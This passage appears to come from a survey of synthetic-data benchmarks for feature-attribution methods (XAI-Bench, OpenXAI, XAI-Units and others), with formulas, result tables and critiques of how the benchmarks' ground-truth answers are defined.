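The first three datasets have independent columns, but many columns in real tables are correlated. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) generate correlated columns with a copula, a distribution that describes how columns depend on one another separately from how each column's values are distributed. In the Gaussian version, a program draws correlated normal values, converts each one to a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the column's own distribution. A researcher can therefore give income a long upper tail and make ages uniform while keeping the two correlated.

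Barr and colleagues' generator makes three kinds of column. Informative columns are inputs to a formula that the user writes, and the label depends on whether the result passes a threshold. Redundant columns are random linear combinations of the informative ones. Nuisance columns are pure noise, and Barr and colleagues suggest looking closely at any feature that ranks below the nuisance columns.

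One of their experiments tested whether correlation changes SHAP's scores. The two columns ranged from −1 to 1, and the formula was

$$y = \cos\frac{\pi x_1^2}{180} - \sin\frac{\pi x_2}{180} + x_1x_2$$

On that range, the cosine is always within 0.0002 of 1 and the sine never exceeds 0.018, so the label depends almost entirely on the product $x_1x_2$, making this effectively another XOR dataset.

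SHAP's scores appeared to shrink when the columns had a correlation of 0.5. Barr and colleagues then gave SHAP the uncorrelated table as its baseline data, and the scores for the same model looked almost the same as before. If the positive rows are those where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, they make up half of the uncorrelated table but about two thirds of the correlated one. The scores for a positive row add up to 1 minus the average output, so this total falls from about 0.5 to 0.33 even if the model hasn't changed. A benchmark that varies the correlation should therefore keep the baseline fixed, or it will mix up the effects of the correlation and the baseline.

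Adding two redundant and two nuisance columns changed SHAP's scores substantially, and they didn't match the original model's scores even after Barr and colleagues added the components together. SHAP's scores may still be correct, because the new network could have used the redundant columns instead of the informative ones. Barr and colleagues provide local ground truth only for some models trained on informative columns alone, and they left categorical columns to future work.

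### Exact conditional distributions in XAI-Bench

In 2021, Liu and colleagues released XAI-Bench, a larger suite of generated tables. Its main measure of correctness uses conditional Shapley values, which are hard to estimate on real tables. But if the columns follow a known multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution, a formula gives the distribution of the remaining columns given the values of any subset.

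Let $K$ be the known features and $U$ the unknown ones, with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. Given the known values $x_K$, the unknown columns are also normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu^* = \mu_U + \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K), \qquad \Sigma^* = \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU}$$

The second formula in the paper has a plus sign where it should have a minus, because learning some of the values can't make the others more uncertain.

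Suppose every column has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If we know that $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, each remaining column has a mean and a variance of 0.67. A program can draw the missing values from this distribution many times, run the model on each completed row, and average the outputs. The distribution is exact, so enough draws make the average as accurate as the researcher needs. A row with 11 columns requires an average for each of 2,048 subsets of columns.

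XAI-Bench can also draw columns from mixtures of Gaussians or from a multinomial distribution, which describes counts with a fixed total. With a total of 1, the multinomial columns would be a one-hot encoding of a single category.

The suite has four kinds of label function. These are the versions for five columns:

| Dataset | Label before rescaling |
|---|---|
| Linear | $4x_1+3x_2+2x_3+x_4$ |
| Nonlinear additive | $\sin x_1+\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3^2+e^{x_4}$ |
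| Piecewise constant | A sum of step functions of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ |
| Piecewise linear | Weights of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 if the columns have a positive sum, otherwise 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Liu and colleagues rescale the labels to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts the mean has an average squared error of 1 on every dataset. The first three functions are additive, so only the piecewise linear one contains interactions. XAI-Bench is therefore a much better test of how methods handle correlation than of how they handle interactions.

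The Shapley score, GT-Shapley, is the Pearson correlation between a method's scores $e$ and the conditional Shapley values of the trained model:

$$\text{GT-Shapley} = r\big(e, \phi^{\text{cond}}\big)$$

The Shapley values come from the model's own outputs, so they correctly describe the model even if it learned the label function badly.

### Results at a correlation of 0.5

Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 rows of the nonlinear additive dataset with a correlation of 0.5 between columns. They compared attribution methods on 100 test rows and averaged the results over ten trials. Higher is better for every score except infidelity, where lower is better.

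| Method | GT-Shapley | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | ROAR | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.465 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.455 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.432 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 | 0.365 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.329 | 0.126 |
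| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.380 | 0.114 |

SHAPR, which Kjersti Aas and co-authors developed for correlated columns, has the best Shapley agreement. But SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values, which the benchmark treats as correct. SHAP treats the columns as independent, so some of the gap between SHAPR's 0.930 and SHAP's 0.810 comes from the difference in definitions. SHAP would have the same kind of advantage if the benchmark treated interventional values as correct. The result shows that SHAPR estimates conditional values well, but SHAP may still give a better answer to a loan applicant who wants to know how the model used the values entered.

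breakDown came last on Shapley agreement and first on monotonicity. It starts with the feature that has the greatest effect on the output, then adds the others one by one. Monotonicity checks whether the changes in output follow the order of the scores as features are added, so Liu and colleagues consider breakDown well suited to it. But its lead is small. SHAPR scored 0.550, random scores reached 0.525, and breakDown's results had a standard deviation of 0.021. The paper also defines monotonicity inconsistently, since changes that get smaller as features are added score better according to the text but worse according to the formula.

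The negative Shapley agreement is more puzzling. In an additive function, the order in which we add features doesn't affect their contributions, so breakDown's single order should give the same scores as averaging over all orders. A network trained on an additive dataset should be roughly additive too, and breakDown should then score about as well as SHAP. Instead, it did worse than random scores, which may point to a problem with how the benchmark ran the software.

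L2X's poor results are also weak evidence about the method. Liu and colleagues gave it 1,000 training rows, and they note that the original version used a million to perform well. All of these figures come from the software and settings of 2021, so a new version of a method would need a new test.

### What happens as columns become nearly identical

Liu and colleagues also raised the correlation between columns from 0 to 0.99. They measured each method's faithfulness by replacing one feature at a time with its expected value given all the others, then correlating the changes in the model's output with the method's attribution scores. On the linear dataset, most methods had faithfulness above 0.9 when the columns were independent. Faithfulness generally fell as the columns became more correlated, and LIME's fell by as much as 90%.

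Some of this fall comes from the test itself. With five columns and a correlation of 0.99, any four columns predict the fifth with a residual standard deviation of about 0.11. Replacing a feature with its expected value given the others therefore barely changes the row, even if the model relies heavily on that feature. The test then compares a method's scores with the effects of these small changes.

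But the test doesn't explain everything, because MAPLE's faithfulness stayed fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant datasets. MAPLE fits a local model to training rows similar to the one being explained, whereas LIME generates its own rows. When columns are nearly identical, many of LIME's rows combine values that never occur together, so the network's outputs on them can be arbitrary.

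### Simulated copies of real tables

Liu and colleagues also tried to make the generated tables more realistic. They started with a table of 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating for each of 4,898 wines. They rescaled the measurements and drew new rows from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances. Each simulated wine got its rating from the most similar real wines.

The paper measures the fit in two ways, the first being Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It averaged 0.20 for the measurements and was 0.23 for the ratings, which the paper considers a good fit. But this measure compares one column at a time, so it can't show whether the copy preserves relationships between columns.

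The second check compared attributions for the same real wines between models trained on the real data and models trained on the simulated data. The mean squared difference was between 0.028 and 0.047 for SHAP and 1.988 for random scores.

The comparison with random scores may make the fit look better than it is. The random scores have a variance of 1, so the squared difference between two of them averages 2. Real attributions are usually much smaller. For an additive model with independent columns and a prediction variance of 1, the average squared Shapley value across 11 columns is only 0.09. A squared difference of 0.028 to 0.047 would be a third to a half of that.

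The problem is clearer with L2X, which had the smallest differences of all, below 0.001, although its Shapley agreement on the simulated wines was −0.108. Its scores add up to 1 for each wine, so both the scores and the differences between them are small.

On the simulated wines, with a decision tree as the model, SHAPR again had the best Shapley agreement (0.945, against 0.825 for SHAP and 0.745 for LIME). But on ROAR it scored 0.549, well below the 0.698 for random scores. The monotonicity of breakDown, which had led on the first dataset, fell to 0.493, the lowest of any method.

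A Gaussian copy also leaves out much of what makes real tables difficult:

- **Categories.** Liu and colleagues treat all 12 columns of a table of forest fires as continuous, although the original records include the month and the day of the week. A Gaussian copy can place a fire between two months.
- **Missing values.** In a loan table, a blank income may mean that the applicant is self-employed, so the blank itself can help predict the outcome. The copy has no blanks.
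- **Rules between columns.** An applicant can't have spent more years in a job than they have been alive, and free sulphur dioxide in a wine can't exceed total sulphur dioxide. A Gaussian distribution can break both rules, and can also produce a negative amount of sugar.
- **Curved relationships.** A Gaussian distribution describes dependence only through covariances. If one column is high at both ends of another column's range and low in the middle, the covariance can be zero, and the copy will make the two columns independent.

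A copula can correct the distribution of each column, which prevents negative sugar values, but it doesn't enforce rules between columns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between realistic data and known answers, and recommend testing the methods with people and on real data afterwards.

In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* (2025), Islam, Weber and colleagues made a synthetic copy of a flight-delay table, partly because the original data were sensitive. They evaluated SHAP and LIME against their own baseline, which derives attributions from the prediction model's parameters. This is a weaker ground truth than XAI-Bench's, because the answers treated as correct come from another attribution method.

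### Later uses of generated tables

Researchers have continued to use XAI-Bench to test new methods. Zhuo and Ge (2024) used it to test IG², a version of integrated gradients that chooses its own baseline and follows a curved path to it. KernelSHAP had the best Shapley agreement, 0.901 against 0.833 for IG². Zhuo and Ge call this unsurprising because KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. IG² had the highest faithfulness score, 0.610 against 0.370 for KernelSHAP.

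Most of that lead may come from the choice of baseline. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.349 on faithfulness with a baseline of zeros, and a version that drew its baselines from the data scored 0.596. The remaining improvement to 0.610 is small.

In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) generated a table from a known function to study networks that produce their own explanations. For each row, such a network outputs a weight for each feature and predicts the weighted sum of the features. The weights are meant to be the attribution, but many sets of weights give the same prediction. If the true function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the row is (2, 4), weights of 1 and 3 give 14, and so do weights of 7 and 0.

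Hammer and colleagues found that two networks can predict about equally well even when one gives a wrong explanation. At one point in their table, the known function's slopes were 0.667 and 0.905, but the original kind of network gave weights of −0.005 and 0.009. A version trained to make its weights match local changes in its output gave 0.656 and 0.913. The networks' prediction errors were almost the same (0.0115 and 0.0118), so accuracy alone would not have shown that the first network's explanation was wrong.

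Generated tables can also serve as training data. Fonseca and Stoyanovich train their explanation system on tables drawn from random causal models. They calculate the Shapley values with several approximation methods so that the system doesn't learn the errors of any single method.

The newest generators combine many label functions in one table. Moustafa (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, uses 12 functions, including concentric spheres, interleaving half-circles and formulas for electrical circuits. Each table has 48 columns and 10,000 rows, with different functions for different groups of rows. It also records which function and features determined each label. Moustafa generated 4,082 tables, trained a standard model on each, and kept 11 that range from the easiest to the hardest to predict.

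Generating a table from known functions gives a detailed ground-truth answer for every row, but the model may not be able to follow the rule behind that answer. In the switch dataset of Chen and colleagues, $x_1$ largely reveals which formula applies. If no column in Moustafa's tables reveals a row's group, a model can't determine which rule to apply, and an attribution that is faithful to the model won't match the ground-truth answer. Moustafa's overall score also gives more weight to the more complex tables, where the model's predictions were worst and it is least likely to follow the rules. *XAI-Units* argues that answers from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the researcher also builds the model by hand.

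## Making sure the model uses the known function

The function used to label a table gives the correct attributions for a trained model only if the model computes the same function. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) raised this problem for graph neural networks, whose inputs are sets of linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule. Some benchmarks for these networks treat a small pattern of links, or motif, as the correct explanation of a graph's class. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) explains that a network's constant terms can make the motif unnecessary, for example if the network outputs that class by default. An attribution method that describes such a network correctly won't identify the motif.

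*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, applies the objection to tabular data. In its example, the label depends only on columns A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model can then predict well from C and D. If it does, the benchmark marks an attribution wrong for correctly crediting those columns.

A model can be highly accurate without using the known function. Suppose that columns A, B, C and D are standard normal, that A and C have a correlation of 0.99, as do B and D, and that the two pairs are independent of each other. If the label is 1 when A + B is positive and 0 otherwise, a model that predicts 1 when C + D is positive and 0 otherwise is right for about 95.5% of rows, although it ignores both columns that determine the label.

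Even perfect accuracy may not show that a model uses the known function. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained an image classifier on pictures in which the objects in the centre and at the edge were both relevant by design. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge. They connect this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models are equally accurate but use different information.

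Conversely, a method can match the answer key without describing the model at all. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that trivial baselines, such as picking a random node or link, recover the expected answer on some graph datasets. Some tables have the same weakness. In the XOR dataset from the previous section, columns 1 and 2 are the correct answer for every row, so a program that always named those two would get a perfect score without running the model.

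### Whether the objection applies to XAI-Bench

Agarwal and colleagues direct their objection at XAI-Bench, among others, but it doesn't apply to that benchmark's main score, which compares attributions with conditional Shapley values calculated from the trained model's own outputs. If the model uses C and D, those reference values change accordingly.

XAI-Bench can still mark a faithful attribution wrong, but for a different reason. Conditional Shapley values also give A and B some credit because they are correlated with C and D, the columns the model uses. Training a model to use A and B instead would only shift that credit to C and D.

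The objection applies to benchmarks that take their answers from the labelling function, including the datasets with a fixed set of relevant features and Katakam's three tables. Researchers have tried to solve the problem by constraining the data, writing the model by hand, or taking the answers from experiments on the trained model.

### Data designed to have one good solution

Agarwal and colleagues try to generate data on which an accurate model has to use the intended features. Their generator, SynthGauss, makes separate clusters of rows, which we could think of as different types of loan applicant. Each cluster $k$ has its own centre $\mu_k$, and the columns vary independently around it:

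$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, I)$$

Each cluster also has a mask $m_k$ of ones and zeros, which selects the relevant columns, and a vector of weights $w_k$. The label depends on the weighted sum of the selected columns:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_{k,j}\, w_{k,j}\, x_j$$

The default version has 20 columns and 10 clusters. Each column has a one-in-four chance of being relevant in a given cluster, and its weight is a random number between −1 and 1. The mask is the correct answer for every row in the cluster.

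Agarwal and colleagues offer a theorem to support this design. The theorem states that if features are independent, clusters are well separated, and each cluster has a single correct ranking of its relevant features, the most accurate model will use the same top features in the same order as the labelling function. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model used different top features, they argue, we could construct a more accurate model that used the correct ones.

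The argument is weakest in claiming that the second model would be more accurate. Suppose a cluster's labels depend on whether a sum $s$ is positive, and column 5 is irrelevant. A model that computes $s(1+x_5^2)$ gets every label right, because $1+x_5^2$ is always positive. But its output depends on $x_5$, so a faithful attribution of that output may credit column 5. Accuracy doesn't detect this dependence because it measures only which side of the threshold the output falls on, while attribution methods usually explain the output itself.

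The main text of *OpenXAI* makes the stronger claim that any accurate model will follow the correct explanation. This is false even for linear models. If the true weights of two independent standard normal columns are 0.50 and 0.49, a model with weights of 0.49 and 0.50 ranks the columns in the wrong order but agrees with the true rule on 99.4% of rows.

SynthGauss doesn't fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. By default, the centre of cluster k has a 6 in column k and zeros elsewhere. Columns are independent within a cluster but not across the whole table, where a value near 6 in column 3 implies a value near 0 in column 4.

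Column 3 also indicates which rule applies to the row, so a good model must use it even when the mask for cluster 3 leaves it out. In the switch dataset from the previous section, the column with this role counts as relevant. Leaving column 3 out makes sense if an attribution describes only small changes, which wouldn't move a row to another cluster. But if the attribution compares the row with an average row, column 3 should often get credit.

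### What the OpenXAI results measure

For the ground-truth results in *OpenXAI*, Agarwal and colleagues tested the methods on a logistic regression and used its coefficients, not the masks, as the correct answer. This avoids the objection because the coefficients belong to the model. The results would therefore be just as valid on ordinary data, and the toolkit reports the same metrics for seven real datasets.

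The table below gives results on the synthetic data. Feature agreement is the share of a method's top features that are also top features in the answer key, and rank agreement also requires them to be in the same positions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the row.

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
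| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.822 | 0.433 |
| Gradient times input | 0.555 | 0.210 |
| SHAP | 0.544 | 0.181 |
| Random scores | 0.155 | 0.052 |

The perfect scores follow from the definitions. If $p$ is the probability that a logistic regression outputs and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of column $j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,\beta_j$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every column, so the gradient always ranks the columns in the same order as the coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues left out the last step of integrated gradients, which multiplies by the distance from the baseline. Their version is therefore an average gradient and gives the same ranking.

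SHAP scores badly because it measures something different from the coefficients, so its low score is not evidence that it misdescribed the model. A coefficient is the same for every row, while a Shapley value also depends on the row's values. In the loan example from the first section, years in the job had a positive coefficient but a negative Shapley value. On a real table of home-equity credit applications, SHAP's feature agreement was 0.195, barely above the 0.149 for random scores.

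A single logistic regression can't learn different weights for each cluster, and it was only 82% accurate on the synthetic data. A neural network reached 90%, but it has no coefficients to compare attributions with, so Agarwal and colleagues tested how faithful its attributions were by adding a little noise to some of the columns and measuring how much the output changed. When they added noise to the top-ranked columns, the output changed by 0.117 for LIME, 0.116 for the gradient, 0.092 for SHAP and 0.053 for random scores. Using only a little noise favours methods based on slopes, so this test has much the same bias as comparing attributions with coefficients.

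### Models written by hand

Researchers can avoid the uncertainties of training by writing the model themselves. Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, generates synthetic classifiers whose reason for each decision is known by design. One such classifier might reject an applicant who has an income below 2 and more than one open loan. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which Guidotti co-wrote, notes that these classifiers can test only methods that rely on inputs and outputs. They can't test integrated gradients, for instance, because rules have no gradients.

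A neural network with weights set by hand can test both kinds of method. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) builds four such LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, to perfectly recognize patterns in artificial languages. Some keep a running count, and others move between a fixed number of states as they read. All five attribution methods tested failed to give the expected explanations.

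Since these networks make no mistakes, poor training can't explain the failures. But knowing how a network works doesn't determine how to divide credit among symbols. If either of two symbols is enough to produce the result, as in the OR function, one researcher might expect both to score high and another only one.

Zhang and colleagues built a larger network, with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, that finds the most common of several colours in an image. It shows how ordinary network components can implement an exact rule. To detect the whole number $N$, the network first computes

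$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, this is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 if it isn't. The detector is then

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N=5$, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A colour consists of three such numbers, for red, green and blue. The network computes the AND of three detectors by adding their outputs, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers count the matching pixels.

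Integrated gradients passed Zhang and colleagues' test when the baseline was the image's background colour, the correct choice, but failed when it was black, a common default that was only slightly darker than the background. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the signs of their scores wrong, so it passed when the team ignored the signs but failed when they scored positive and negative attributions separately.

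They also used the network to study deletion tests. In one version, colours outside the designed set don't affect the output, while in the other they trigger random connections, to imitate how a trained network can behave on unfamiliar inputs. The table shows how well three substitute tests ranked the attribution methods, measured by Spearman correlation with the ranking from the known answer.

| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours disrupt the output |
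|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion adds pixels in order of their scores, and Sensitivity-N compares the total score of a group of pixels with the effect of removing them. Unfamiliar inputs made all three tests less reliable, and the ranking from insertion became essentially unrelated to the correct one. The two columns differ only in how the network responds to unfamiliar colours, so this is stronger evidence against the tests than a low score on a trained model.

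Zhang and colleagues claim only that failing their test counts against a method meant to work for any network of this type. A method that passes may still fail on other networks.

### Tests of one behaviour at a time

For tabular data, *XAI-Units* pairs small hand-built networks with data that test a single behaviour each. One network computes a weighted sum, and others compute AND and OR. In others, one feature cancels another, changes another's weight, or has an effect when its value is zero. The benchmark also includes a trained network for each task, so users can see how much the results depend on training.

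The table gives the mean squared error of two methods' attributions, so lower is better. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features. The last column gives the trained network's prediction error. The handwritten networks make no errors.

| Behaviour | Integrated gradients, handwritten | Integrated gradients, trained | Shapley sampling, handwritten | Shapley sampling, trained | Trained network's prediction error |
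|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Cancellation | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.160 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| Meaningful zero | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 1.100 |
| AND | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| OR | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.002 |

Most attributions are less accurate on the trained networks. *XAI-Units* considers this unsurprising, because an imperfect network may not follow the intended function.

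The AND result shows how a small prediction error can hide a larger problem. With ten inputs, all of them are true in only one of the 1,024 possible rows. If every row is equally common and the outputs are 1 and −1, a network that always outputs "false" has a mean squared error of only 0.004. The correct attribution for any "false" row depends on a comparison with the row where everything is true, so if the network gets that one row wrong, a faithful attribution can disagree with the ground truth on almost every row. This may have happened in some of the five training runs.

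Writing the model by hand doesn't make the ground-truth scores correct, however. In the interaction test, the weight of a continuous feature, such as salary, depends on a category, such as whether the applicant is old or young. Suppose the weight is 0.2 for young applicants, coded as 0, and 0.5 for old ones, coded as 1. An old applicant with a salary of 3 gets an output of 1.5. To calculate the ground-truth scores, the benchmark sets the salary to zero first and then the category. Setting the salary to zero removes the whole 1.5, so changing the category afterward has no effect. The category therefore always gets a ground-truth score of zero, even though it determines the salary's weight.

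But if this applicant were young, the output would be 0.6 instead of 1.5. Shapley values average over both orders and give 1.05 to salary and 0.45 to age. The benchmark counts this split as an error, although the split describes the interaction better than a score of zero for age does. The 0.073 for Shapley sampling therefore isn't evidence that the method handles interactions badly.

The test for a meaningful zero has a similar problem. *XAI-Units* gives the example of a heart rate of zero, which indicates cardiac arrest, and says that a method should ideally give this feature a nonzero score. But the printed formula defines the correct score as the change in output when the feature is set to zero, so a feature that is already zero has a correct score of zero. Methods with a baseline of zero get perfect results, which is consistent with the formula but doesn't show that they can detect a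 meaningful zero.

In the cancellation test, integrated gradients did worse on the handwritten network than on the trained one. *XAI-Units* suggests that cancellation in the handwritten network reduces the slopes inside it to zero, while training spreads the same behaviour over many units. A small example shows why this matters. Let $x$ be a number between 0 and 100, and let $c$ be 1 if it is cancelled and 0 if not. Two possible models are

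$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100c), \qquad f_2 = x(1-c)$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ give the same output for every valid row. For $x=2$ and $c=1$, with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (0, 0) for $f_1$ and (1, −1) for $f_2$. The difference comes from inputs such as $c=0.5$, which no row can contain. For categorical features, a gradient method's score can therefore depend on a design choice that doesn't affect any real prediction.

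The benchmark's answer for this row is (2, −2) because it again removes the features in one fixed order. The exact Shapley values are (1, −1), so they can't get a perfect score on this test either.

For AND and OR, *XAI-Units* computes the correct attributions by comparing each row with a baseline. If the output is true, every input in the baseline is false. If the output is false, every input in the baseline is true. The change in output is divided equally among the inputs that differ from the baseline. For an OR with two true inputs, each gets half the credit, even though removing either one alone would have no effect. *XAI-Units* does not specify the correct attributions for formulas in general, including XOR, because it is hard to choose a baseline for them.

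Known models also help find software errors. One network adds the same amount to the score of every class for certain features, so those features can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLift should give them almost no credit, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. The cause was a normalization step that Captum applied at the wrong point, and correcting it reduced the error to zero. With a trained network, it would have been easy to blame the attribution method or the model instead.

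Nobody can write a useful language model by hand, so for text *XAI-Units* fine-tunes a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". Two versions of the model both respond correctly to the word 100% of the time. The second was trained more aggressively, which reduced its accuracy on maths problems from about 50% to 8%. Attribution methods are scored by how much of the attribution falls on the trigger word. Feature ablation, which removes one token at a time, scored 1.000 for the second model and only 0.078 for the first. Accuracy alone therefore couldn't show how strongly the other tokens still affected the response.

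### Changing the inputs of a trained model

A researcher can also accept whatever the trained model has learned and find the correct answer by experiment. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* does this by lowering one feature by one level and recording the change in the model's output. Its table has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

$$0.5\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2} + 0.25\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2} + 0.125\sin\frac{\pi x_3}{2} > 0.6$$

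The network trained on this table has precision and recall of 0.98. The answer key describes what the network does even where its prediction is wrong, so high accuracy isn't essential. This answers Faber and colleagues' objection.

| Method | Similarity (higher is better) | Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
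| DeepLift | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

LORE explains a prediction with rules learned from similar rows, and the framework converts the rules into scores. The gradient's large lead is built into the test. If $\delta$ is the size of one step, here 0.01, the correct score is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x - \delta\,\mathbf{e}_j) \approx \delta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

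where $\mathbf{e}_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for the others. The step is the same for every feature, so it cancels when the scores become shares of the total, and the answer is almost exactly the gradient. The small remaining difference comes from the curvature of the network's output within a single step, along with any rounding error.

Integrated gradients, DeepLift, KernelSHAP and LIME used zero as their baseline, so they measured a much larger change. We can compare the two questions for the row (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), using the sum inside the labelling rule instead of the network's output:

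| | $x_1 = 0.9$ | $x_2 = 0.5$ | $x_3 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect of lowering each feature by one level | 21% | 46% | 32% |
| Share of the effect of lowering each feature to zero | 72% | 26% | 3% |

The first feature contributes most of the sum, but its sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small decrease in the feature barely changes the sum. An attribution that matched the second row of the table exactly would have a similarity of only about 0.50 with the first row. The benchmark's results therefore can't show that LIME or KernelSHAP describes the network less faithfully than the gradient does, though a user who wants to know the effect of a small change should still use the gradient.

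Small steps also work poorly for functions with thresholds. Far from the threshold, the network's output may be almost flat, so the correct shares divide up a tiny change. For a feature with only two values, one step removes it completely, so both inputs of an OR would get a correct score of zero when both are true.

### How much of an error belongs to the network

Katakam instead calculates the correct attribution from the labelling function. Each class has a score, such as a weighted sum of five columns, and the label is the class with the highest score after random noise is added. The correct attribution is gradient times input on the class's noise-free score, as a share of the total.

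The comparison includes gradient times input on the trained network. This method uses the same formula as the answer key, and its gradient can be calculated exactly. Yet on the linear dataset its Spearman correlation with the answer key was only 0.521, compared with 0.559 for integrated gradients, 0.642 for SHAP, 0.696 for LIME and 0.707 for Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG.

Ties among the irrelevant columns limit the correlation to about 0.76, even when the relevant columns are ranked perfectly. This limit accounts for roughly half of the gap between 0.521 and 1. The rest must come from differences between the network's class scores and the labelling function's, because the method makes no approximation.

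Some of these differences probably come from overfitting to the noisy labels. Gradient times input put 30% of its attribution on irrelevant columns, compared with 7% for AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradients. If the network does respond to an irrelevant column in a particular row, filtering hides a response that the plain gradient shows. AGOP-IxG's higher score is good evidence that it recovers the labelling function better, but not that it describes the network better.

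The class scores can also differ without any overfitting. Suppose a column has weights of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6 for the three classes. Raising its value increases all three scores by similar amounts, so it barely affects which class is predicted. A network could give the column weights of 0, −0.1 and 0.1 and make the same predictions. For the first class, the answer key would still give the column credit based on a weight of 1.5, while a faithful attribution for the network would give it none. Katakam draws the sizes of the weights from 0.5 to 2 and their signs at random, so about a quarter of the relevant columns have the same sign for all three classes.

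The published results don't show how much of the error comes from the attribution methods and how much from the network. Running the methods on the labelling function itself, as Oh did for interaction scores, would separate the two.

The interaction dataset adds a disagreement over how to divide credit. Its three class scores are

$$s_1 = x_1x_2 + x_3, \qquad s_2 = x_4x_5 + x_6, \qquad s_3 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_5$$

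The other 14 columns are irrelevant. AGOP-IxG did best on all three measures of accuracy:

| Method | Spearman correlation | Precision at 6 | Share on noise columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Gradient times input | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
| LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

LIME did only slightly better than spreading the attribution evenly over all 20 columns, which would put 70% of it on noise. A local linear model is a poor fit for a product of two columns. Ties again make the correlations look lower than they should. Even a perfect ranking would score only 0.62 to 0.70, depending on the class.

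Gradient times input also counts a product twice. In a row with $x_1=1$, $x_2=1.5$ and $x_3=1$ where the first class wins, the product $x_1x_2$ is 1.5. The formula gives the full 1.5 to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 1 to $x_3$. If the columns are independent with averages of zero, Shapley values split the product into 0.75 each for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which puts $x_3$ first. SHAP can therefore get the order "wrong" even if its estimates are exact and the network has learned the function perfectly.

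Katakam leaves out misclassified rows to limit the effect of imperfect training, reasoning that the network may have used different features to reach a wrong answer. This removes about 8% of the test rows from the linear dataset and 16% from the interaction dataset. But a network can also predict correctly using the wrong features, as in the example with columns C and D.

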